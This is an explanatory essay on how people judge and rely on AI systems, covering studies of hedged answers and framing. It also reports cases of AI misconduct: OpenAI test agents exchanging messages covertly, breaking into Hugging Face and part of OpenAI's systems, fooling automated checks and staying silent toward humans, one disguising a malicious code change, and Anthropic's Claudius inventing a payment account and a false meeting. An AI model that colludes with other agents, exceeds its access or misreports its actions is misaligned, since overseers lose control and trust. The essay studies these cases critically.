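The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. The impersonal hedge changed both in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from the questions the AI got wrong. On the questions it got right, the groups that saw hedges did no worse than the group that saw none. Over-reliance therefore fell without a rise in under-reliance, although a good deal of it remained. People without AI answers still did slightly better, perhaps because 93 percent of them reported searching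 the web, compared with 19 percent of those who saw unhedged answers.

The first-person hedge may have worked by making clear whose doubt it was. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of people who had seen the first-person wording mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7 percent of those who had seen the impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. "It's not clear" can mean that nobody knows, which gives people little reason to look further, while "I'm not sure" leaves open the possibility that someone else knows. Ratings of human-likeness barely changed, so the hedge did not work by making the system seem more like a person.

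Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. It could help only by making people more sceptical in general, which is a good policy when half of the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, people answered correctly despite a wrong AI answer 52 percent of the time when it had a hedge and 44 percent when it did not. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92 to 89 percent.

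If those effects stayed the same, first-person hedges placed at random would help only when the system was right less than about 74 percent of the time. If it was right 90 percent of the time, people would give about two fewer correct answers for every hundred hedged ones. Impersonal hedges would help only below about 57 percent, because they lowered people's accuracy on the AI's right answers much more than first-person hedges did, from 95 to 83 percent. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the placement of hedges matters more as an assistant gets more accurate.

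The more effective hedge also made people less willing to use the system. A company that chose between hedges based on customers' preferences might well pick the less effective one.

### What the model's confidence reveals

A model needs some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong to place its hedges well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured whether models have such a signal and whether it reaches readers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

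The researchers scored both sets of estimates in two ways. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. If someone gave ten answers a 90 percent chance of being right and six were right, the gap for that bin would be 30 points. The calibration error is the average gap, with more weight on bins that hold more answers. The second measure was the separation score that Barkan and colleagues used, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

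The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' confidence scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about their mistakes that was missing from their explanations. In the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, much as slower replies seem more intelligent.

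Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sound too sure. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

In another experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers understood these cues and gave lower estimates after "I am not sure". But people can react very differently to phrases that seem similar. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used a simulated trivia task, found that people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Many speakers would use the last two interchangeably, so developers can't assume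 a phrase will convey the probability they intend.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. This simulation could understate the benefit, because no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout, and people who used one for weeks might learn to take its hedges seriously.

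Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

In Kim and colleagues' study, hedges improved participants' answers, perhaps because participants could look things up. A hedge is mainly useful as a signal to check, so it helps most where checking is easy. Liao and Sundar similarly found that trust in a false health claim fell only among people who clicked through to the evidence.

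GPT-3.5 is out of date, but a model's confidence is still an imperfect guide to its mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that scores for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its valid ones.

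A hypothetical example shows what hedges could achieve within that range. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it hedges on 14 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, its separation score is 0.75.

| What the user does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every hedged answer | 6 | 16 | 0 |
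| Checks every hedged answer | 6 | 0 | 30 |

Rejecting every hedged answer increases the total number of errors from 20 to 22. A user who accurately checks the 30 hedged answers, rather than all 100, catches 14 of the 20 mistakes. In this example, over-reliance falls without any rise in under-reliance, but only because the user checks those answers.

### Introducing the assistant as a beginner

Mollick thought a more obviously fallible character, such as his stressed-out intern Sydney, might make people more careful. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had already tried something similar in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). In their first experiment, 140 Americans planned a holiday with what they believed was a travel bot. The researchers described it as modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler"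 or an "inexperienced teenager", or gave no description.

Customer-support workers played the bot, typing answers from a database of hotels and flights. They did not know which description each participant had seen, so all participants got similarly competent service.

As expected, people who were told the bot was like a toddler or a teenager gave it lower ratings for likely usability before the conversation. They rated it 2.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.10 for those told it was like a professional or an executive and 2.99 for those given no description. After the conversation, the people with lower expectations gave the higher usability rating (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using the bot (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, because people judged the bot against what they had expected.

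A modest introduction may therefore lose its effect after one good conversation. That is harmless if the system is good at everything the user will ask of it. But if its ability is uneven, someone pleasantly surprised by an "intern" on an easy request could end up trusting it more than someone who expected a professional and noticed the faults.

The experiment can't show whether this happens, because Khadpe and colleagues collected opinions and did not plant wrong answers for people to accept or reject. Companies also may not want to try it, since potential users in another of the team's experiments were more drawn to systems whose descriptions suggested competence and warmth.

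### Announcing the assistant's motives

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues varied what people heard about an AI's intentions in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). They had 310 people chat with a mental health companion and consider whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American, one group heard that the program only completed text and had no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice to sell a service. About half of the participants talked to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

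The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| What people heard | GPT-3 is trustworthy | GPT-3 gives effective advice | ELIZA is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |
| It is caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |

The announced motive affected ratings of GPT-3 but made no detectable difference to ratings of ELIZA, which were poor regardless. Comparing the two systems gives a rough version of the test by Jacovi and colleagues, in which researchers change the system and measure how much trust changes. Among people who heard that the program had no motives, GPT-3 scored 2.7 points higher than ELIZA for trustworthiness, while changing the announcement moved GPT-3's score by at most 1.3 points. The system therefore mattered about twice as much as what people had heard about it. But GPT-3 is also far more fluent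 than ELIZA, so people may have been responding to its fluency and not to the quality of its advice.

People were less likely to believe a warning about the AI than a reassurance. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 percent of those told the AI was caring believed it, compared with 44 percent of those told it was manipulative. But Ed Finn, one of the researchers, argues in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023) that trust is very hard to regain after a bad start.

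That is his opinion, not a measured result, and Khadpe and colleagues' participants quickly got over their low expectations. Doubts about an assistant's ability may be easier to overcome than doubts about its honesty. A good answer is evidence that the assistant is competent, but it does little to rule out manipulation, because a manipulative salesman would also be helpful at first.

People's beliefs about the AI may also have affected the conversation. According to MIT News, conversations grew more positive when users believed the AI was empathetic and more negative when they thought it was malicious. The published data support the negative half of this claim better. When people thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and the model's became more negative over time. The messages of people who thought it was caring showed no clear trend.

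A description of a chatbot can thus become partly true of its tone, because the model responds to the way people write to it. The experiment provides no evidence that the chatbot's advice got better or worse. It also cannot show whether over-reliance or under-reliance changed, because the researchers asked for impressions and did not measure whether the advice was sound.

### Plainer descriptions

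If human-like language makes people trust AI too much, plain descriptions should make them trust it less. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) with 16 fictional products in eight pairs, such as two tutoring apps or two systems for drones. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from each pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms. They then chose the one they would trust more, the one they thought would give better output, or both.

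Overall, people were no more likely to choose the products described in human terms. The team probably did not favour this result, since it included Inie and Bender, who have since argued that such language gives a false impression of understanding.

Some wording may still affect trust. In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, when asked about personal trust, people chose descriptions with verbs of thought, such as "know" or "decide", about 57 percent of the time. But the researchers conclude that the combination of product type and wording mattered more than human-like language in general. The products did not exist, so the study could not test whether either kind of description led people to accept wrong answers.

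Later experiments support plain descriptions more strongly. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory responses. Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to testing both kinds of error. When they called their mathematics system a "black box" instead of "Morgan", fewer people used it for everything, but the share who made other poor choices, such as never using it, hardly changed.

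In that experiment, over-reliance fell without an obvious rise in under-reliance, though the groups were small. The plain label may have helped mainly by leaving participants free to learn from the results they saw. Inie and colleagues' participants saw only the description, so they had no results to learn from.

### Plainer answers

Developers could also remove human-like wording from what an assistant writes. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) gives examples such as "I", "how are you doing?" and "happy to help!". It notes that different expressions might have different effects, and that researchers still know little about how to make outputs less human-like or reduce the harm they may do. The task is especially difficult for text, because people invented language to talk to one another and much of it is about people.

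The evidence on hedges weighs against removing every human-like expression. A rule against the word "I" would replace "I'm not sure, but...", which clearly improved people's answers, with something like "It's not clear, but...", which may not have. A system could drop "how are you doing?" without this loss, because the greeting is the same whether the next answer is right or wrong.

This suggests keeping the human habits that help people judge which of an assistant's answers to trust. Hesitation can help if the assistant hesitates more often when it is wrong. Small talk, a cheerful tone or a confident opening that appears with every answer can change people's impression of the assistant, but it can't help them choose between its answers.

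### Telling people that it is an AI

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act more broadly requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

People can't always tell when a supposed bot is really a human. In Khadpe and colleagues' first experiment, a person played the bot, and only 13 participants showed any suspicion, mostly because of a typing error or a slow reply.

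People can rely too much on an answer even when they know it comes from an AI. Everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew they were reading answers from "AI System A". When those answers were wrong and expressed no uncertainty, people gave the same wrong answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent among people who had not seen the AI's answers. The experiment had no comparison group that was unaware the answers came from an AI, so over-reliance might have been worse without the label.

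The experiment on unsupported beliefs did vary whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an "expert", and they changed their minds by about as much either way. The system was arguing against conspiracy theories and similar claims, so people who resisted it because it was an AI would mostly have been making a mistake. The result is some evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI need not make them rely on it too little, but it doesn't show whether telling them would protect them from a system that was wrong.

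A label could also include the system's error rate, but Khadpe et al. and Inie et al. both cite research suggesting that performance figures alone do not give ordinary users accurate expectations.

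## Case report: an AI security incident retold as a history of civilizations

Most people learn about AI from the news rather than from tutorials or product labels. In the summer of 2026, they could read about one AI security incident in two technical reports or in a story with heroes. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

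OpenAI's report on the incident is 38 pages long. The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is 91 pages long and describes about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board. Two of its writers are on the staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three days after the 91-page report appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", an essay that retold both reports in what he called plain English.

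### Philip, Alexander and three civilizations

In Patel's story, the agents founded three civilizations, one after another. The first began during training in May and ended in early July, when OpenAI fixed a fault and wiped the agents' messages without realising what they were. The second attacked Hugging Face. The third, made up of agents running a newer model, found the second's messages and took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel compares the agent that founded the second civilization's message board to Philip of Macedon, and its successor to Philip's son, Alexander the Great.

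The Korea Times points out that neither report mentions "civilizations". The agents did call themselves a "collective", and OpenAI uses "agent collectives" in a heading of its report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated only the second period, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the first and third civilizations. Patel tells his readers this, and complains that nobody independent has examined the takeover of OpenAI's systems.

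The comparison with Macedon fits in some ways. The first agent passed its notes to a second, which had the same task and a larger computing budget. The second agent then organised hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agent called "Alexander" was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, although the historical Alexander is famous for conquest. Other agents led the attack, and the search that made it possible seems to have started with "Philip". Philip was still running and testing other agents' results later on the day Alexander arrived, although the essay has Philip leaving at that point. A reader who knew some ancient history and relied on the comparison would guess wrongly about which agent led the attack.

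### Four phrases checked against the report

The table compares four of Patel's phrases with the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Phrase in the essay | Finding in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents would "sacrifice their own performance on the evaluation" | Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others | Supported |
| "Giddy with excitement" | Agents wrote excited notes when they found the message board | Partly supported: the words, not the feeling |
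| "Omertà" | No agent alerted a human | Partly supported: the silence, not a code of silence |
| "A human-subjective-week" of frustration | Agents worked for hours on impossible tasks | Added by the story |

The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice". One with a very large budget left wrote "Sacrifice rational" when it agreed to end its run early. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, so they thought they had little to lose. Patel answers this objection by citing an agent whose "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. That agent also reasoned that an earlier mistake had lowered the value of its run, and it went ahead only after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

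The essay also calls the volunteers "brave comrades", which the report does not support. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before finishing its own task, because it judged the risk too high for so small a benefit. The essay leaves out this withdrawal, which a reader who thought of the agents as loyal soldiers would not expect.

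The agents' writing does express excitement. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" is a direct quotation. Other examples are paraphrases, because OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Patel quotes one such paraphrase after writing that the founding agent was "delighted by this underground brotherhood it had created". But that agent apparently thought the others had discovered messaging for themselves, and did not fully understand that it had inspired them. The story therefore attributes to the agent not only delight but also pride in having founded the group.

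Omertà is the Mafia's code of silence, and people who keep it are protecting one another. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and in those cases the agents mostly reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. The agents wrote a great deal about fooling automated checks but very little about hiding from people, although the investigators warn that their search could have missed stronger examples. A company that thinks its agents are protecting one another may try to break their loyalty, when giving them an obvious way to report problems might do more good.

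The "human-subjective-week" is the least supported of the four. Patel hedges it with "probably", and he may have meant that agents do a person's week of work in a few hours, which someone could measure. But he wrote about how the time felt, which no one can determine from the agents' messages or running times.

### Patel's reply

Patel answered his critics in an addendum. He sees no value in avoiding words for intentions, motives and teamwork if the agents' behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He writes that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call it a civilization. He also thinks the vocabulary matters less than whether smarter models could manipulate the training of their successors, and that readers who believe this is possible should worry whatever they call the systems.

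Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped research the essay but took no part in the investigation, told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026) that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human terms. The report supports his claim, as Wijk and colleagues write throughout that agents believed, wanted and hoped for things, and describe some of the reasoning as altruistic.

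This is a good defence of words like "believed" and "wanted", and Goedecke has defended human terms on similar grounds. But it doesn't cover "giddy", "brave" or "brotherhood", since the report explains the same behaviour without them. The agents' own use of the word "collective" is also weaker support than Patel suggests, because a language model learns to write from people and will probably describe any group in the words people use.

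### Objections to the mental terms

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading" the day after it appeared. Roberts quotes several of his objections in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*. Seth objected to the subjective week because the agents "do not experience anything", and to "giddy with excitement" because agents are lines of code, which do not feel emotions, assume things, want things or figure things out. He accepts that the essay never explicitly calls the agents alive, but notes that it repeatedly says they die.

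Seth's position on feelings is strong, at least in the sense that nobody observed any. His objection to "assume" and "want" is much weaker. The agents spent days trying to get past a check on how they had found their answers, but OpenAI had never built such a check. It is hard to explain why they did this without saying that they assumed the check existed.

A commenter on Cal Newport's blog makes the same point as a prediction that the agents would not have done much of what they did if they had not "believed" in the check. Researchers could test this by running similar agents and telling some of them how the scoring works. Seth, quoted by Axios, instead says that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". That comparison helps only someone who already knows what shapes the agents' behavior, which here includes what they had read about the test.

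### Objections about attention and incentives

Seth also argues that the essay draws attention away from weak safeguards and from technical faults that people could learn from. He worries that readers who think the agents have a life of their own will demand legal rights for them.

Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes a related complaint from Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT. He thinks the agents did not want to escape or to sacrifice themselves. Telling readers to "follow the money", he argues that AI companies are in a race, and that anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive.

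If Catalini is right, this could explain why OpenAI's safeguards were weak, but not why the agents cooperated or attacked this particular company. He comes closer to explaining their behaviour in another remark quoted by Axios, where he says they had no evil intent and were solving the kind of problem that developers had repeatedly trained them on. Even this description of the agents as solving a problem uses the language of purpose that Patel defends.

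The essay acknowledges OpenAI's part in the affair. Patel calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and OpenAI's scoring program "lazy", and explains that OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. So the critics' claim must be that readers remember Alexander and forget the scoring program. That may well be true, as may the wider argument about who gets the blame, but none of the critics offers evidence about what readers remembered.

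### Objections about how the system works

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport tries to replace the story with a technical explanation. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It prompts a language model with the task and the steps so far, carries out the next step the model suggests, and repeats. On a long job the prompt becomes too cluttered, so the main loop hands single steps to secondary loops that start with a fresh prompt. He concludes that an "agent swarm" is really a way of managing prompts.

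Readers objected that the agents in the incident were not parts of one job. On 1 September, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops at once. These had begun leaving messages for one another, which he calls the most unexpected part of the incident. On this point, the story of civilizations had given readers a better picture than the first version of the technical account. A mechanical description can also mislead when its author assumes that the system works in a familiar way.

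Newport also objects to taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, since it may not show how a model reached its answer. A model trained on many stories about AI running amok may also write in the same style when a prompt mentions that it is an AI. He thinks the dramatic passages were probably tropes, added to justify actions after the fact.

This seriously weakens the case for reading "Sacrifice rational" as a confession. But the text must have had some effect, because agents acted on one another's messages. In a case from OpenAI's report, an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Venkatesh Rao, a writer who discusses this case, suggests changing what an agent writes to itself, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its actions change. If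 they do, the words helped cause the actions, even if the words were false.

### Objections about the security of the environment

The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues, in Rao's summary, that nobody can judge how good a system is at attacking without knowing how well defended its targets were. OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents, with reduced safeguards, into a poorly isolated environment and had not watched them closely enough. In her view, words like "rogue" blur the difference between a system that acts on its own and one that pursues a badly specified objective in a badly secured environment.

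Another security specialist, Keirstead, told The Stack that with proper monitoring OpenAI would have known as soon as the agents broke out. The argument about language also began before Patel wrote anything. Scientific American had asked Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, whether the incident was really a case of running amok, and he said no.

Readers measure a conqueror by the territory he takes, so a story about conquerors makes Khlaaf's point easy to miss. The same agents, with the same abilities, would have taken less from a better-defended company. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar says he would prefer a drier style, closer to an official report on a plane crash. Such a report would normally describe the flight conditions as well as what the pilot did.

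The agents' abilities were also uneven, which neither conquest nor weak security explains. They broke into a real company, yet never found out that the check they expected did not exist. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted the answers they already had within hours of setting up the message board. Patel reports this clearly, and it is probably the most useful fact in his essay for readers who want to know what such agents can and can't do.

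### How an apt comparison goes too far

Semafor wrote that the essay "was compelling because it was understandable." In the same article, it noted that ancient civilizations are best known for conquering, and that if the agents are Romans, humanity represents the barbarians. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted to conquer humanity, an idea that came with the word "civilization".

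Rao calls this "narrative overcompletion" in an essay he wrote with the help of AI. He compares it to the daydreams of Walter Mitty, the character in a 1939 James Thurber story who drives past a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. The hospital and its connection with surgery are real, but Mitty imagines the rest. Similarly, messages that outlast the agents who wrote them do resemble an inheritance, but once readers accept that resemblance, the genre adds mortality, loyalty and ambition, which nobody observed.

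To prevent this, Rao recommends distinguishing between what an agent did, how it described itself, what function the action served, and what the agent is or feels. Saying that an agent used its remaining computing resources on an experiment that could help only later agents is close to observation, while saying that it sacrificed itself for its comrades fills in a story around it. He accepts that the second version may be easier to remember, but it should not count as evidence of comradeship.

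He also separates three kinds of autonomy that the word "civilization" conflates. The agents clearly showed planning autonomy, since they devised projects nobody had given them. They showed organisational autonomy to some extent, dividing up the work and making rules for stopping one another. But one agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and the agents had been trained to work together. Goal autonomy, the free choice of a new ultimate aim, has not been demonstrated. As far as anyone has shown, the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

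Rao thinks the sceptics make the opposite mistake. They notice that the agents had no new goal and that the security failures were ordinary, and conclude that nothing interesting happened. He proposes fixing the security faults, giving many agents a safe place to leave messages, and seeing whether they organise themselves again. If they did, bad security would explain how the agents escaped but not why they cooperated.

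A false story can still lead to sensible action. Rao's example is a robot in Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), which runs a power station perfectly because it worships the energy converter. Someone who believed in agent civilizations might likewise be right to demand better isolation and monitoring. But that would not make the story true, and the believer might misjudge other questions, such as whether an agent would report a fault if it could.

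### The investigators' AI assistants

Some of the drama may predate Patel's account. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

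The investigators warn that this model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, an omission the investigators call substantially misleading. They fear that the anecdotes the model selected may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were.

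The figures on motives need the same caution, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the AI's labels carefully. The AI examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled their stated reasons, with several allowed per agent. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them, and a wish to help other agents or the collective in only 21. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", but by this count few of the agents gave that as a reason for joining the attack.

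A reader of the essay is several steps away from the events. The agents described what they were doing, an AI summarised their descriptions, the investigators selected from the summaries, and Patel turned the selection into a story. Rao points out that at each step it is tempting to treat the previous step's interpretation as an observation. Rao's own essay, partly written by AI, adds another step, although it quotes the investigators' warning accurately.

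### Many readers, one recorded change of mind

The dispute reached a large audience. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reproduces Seth's post criticizing the essay, which shows 1.3 million views. According to Roberts, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose linked to the essay and wrote of agents that set aside their qualms while "conscientious objectors" failed to stop them.

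Many of these readers would never have opened 129 pages of technical reports. The essay may well have taught them true and important things, for example that OpenAI noticed the fault in July but missed the message board. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers learned these things from it.

The only direct evidence of how a reader understood the essay is one person's account. Roberts, who has no background in technology, finished it believing that the agents were sentient. He then watched a talk by Seth, read other experts, and came to resent the way Patel had "toyed" with his perceptions. Other readers may have taken the language as a figure of speech and had no reason to write about it. Roberts's new understanding may also be flawed. In summarising Seth, he writes of software that was "improperly coded", but much of the agents' behaviour came from training, not from a programmer's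 mistakes.

A fair comparison would give some people the essay and others a crash report of the same length, then ask both groups the same questions. Did the agents try to hide from people? Did the agent called Alexander lead the attack? Would the agents have behaved differently if they had known how the scoring worked? The first two questions have at least provisional answers in the investigators' report, but answering the third would require a new experiment on agents.

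## Case reports: AI characters in public view

Readers of Patel's essay knew its agents only from his account, but in other cases people could watch an AI character at work or read what it had posted. Two early examples became famous. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, that it was sentient. Google denied this. In 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

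Both stories relied on what a chatbot had written about itself. The conversations were good evidence of how convincingly it could write, but they revealed little about its other abilities. This suggests that a character helps people understand an AI system when they can check its actions against a record of results, but misleads them when they accept what it says about itself as evidence. Four more recent cases mostly fit this rule, although people can misread a record too.

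### Claudius the shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, which was called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

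Claudius did some of this well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, and it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, gave away a tungsten cube, and priced other metal cubes below what it had paid for them. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

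The character explains some of these mistakes. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave so many discounts because its training had made it too eager to help. Anyone who pictured a shopkeeper who hates to disappoint customers could have predicted the discounts, but not the invented payment account. Claudius also didn't learn as a person would. When an employee questioned its 25 percent staff discount, since almost all its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

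On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

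Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, where security staff told it that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal. Its instructions had stated that it was a digital agent. A model trained on human writing can easily slip into a human character, but Anthropic doesn't know what set off this episode.

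The April Fool's story was a more dangerous mistake than the claim about the blazer, which nobody was likely to believe. The story was a plausible account of a malfunction, given by the system that had malfunctioned. Anthropic knew it was false only because its security staff could say that they had never held the meeting it described.

### The shop's second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also opened shops in New York and London. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

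Claudius also got a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, as we might expect under a strict manager. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Cash.

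People expect a manager to catch an employee's mistakes, partly because the manager is a different person. Cash and Claudius had different names and jobs but ran on the same model, and they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed setting a price in advance for onions they would buy in January, both were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

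The table compares some of the agents' messages and notes with what happened.

| What the agents wrote | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claudius would get rid of discount codes | It was offering them again within days |
| Security staff had told Claudius about an April Fool's joke | There was no such meeting |
| Claudius should "execute with discipline" | Cash approved most requests for leniency |
| Revenue was $12,287.25 short of the target | By the other figures in Cash's message, it was $12,350.80 short |
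| The business had an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" | It had shops in three cities on two continents |

Readers could still draw overly broad conclusions from the business results. In Futurism, Al-Sibai took the first phase to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Six months later, The Decoder reported that the shop was profitable. Anthropic was more cautious, writing that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items and that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

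The results also can't show how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. Its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and fewer demands for discounts would have raised profits even if Claudius had been no better at refusing them. Anthropic also supplied the model, most of the customers and the published figures. As a partial check, it let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop, and they too found ways to get things for free.

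### Agents on a live stream

Anthropic also used a game to show the public what its models could do. In February 2025 it began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, with the model's written reasoning beside the game. The company presented the game as a measure of progress. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges by beating gym leaders. Viewers also saw it spend days lost in a cave.

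AI Digest, which produces explainers and demonstrations about AI, opened its AI Village two months later. Agents based on several companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat, and the public can watch them work towards a goal. Their first project raised about $2,000 for charity. The organisers want people to see for themselves what agents can and can't do.

Badges and donations are easy to count, so viewers don't have to rely on the agents' own reports of progress. They can also test their impressions of a character's mood. If a model writes that it is panicking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did while playing *Pokémon*, viewers can see whether its next moves get worse.

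However, a total does not show how much the model contributed to the result. A model playing *Pokémon* depends on software that gives it information about the game and stores its notes, so a better score may come from better software. In the AI Village, some donors may have given because they enjoyed watching AI agents try to raise money. The same agents might raise much less for charity if nobody were watching.

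Viewers may also generalise badly. Someone who watches a model get lost in a children's game might conclude that it can't write a useful program, the sort of mistake Dreyfuss and Raux found in their experiments. Audience figures can't show whether this happens. Organisers could instead randomly assign some people to watch for a month and others not to watch, then ask both groups to predict, before each new project, which parts the agents will manage. If those who watched made better predictions, they would have learned something about the agents' abilities from the demonstration.

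### Grok's apology

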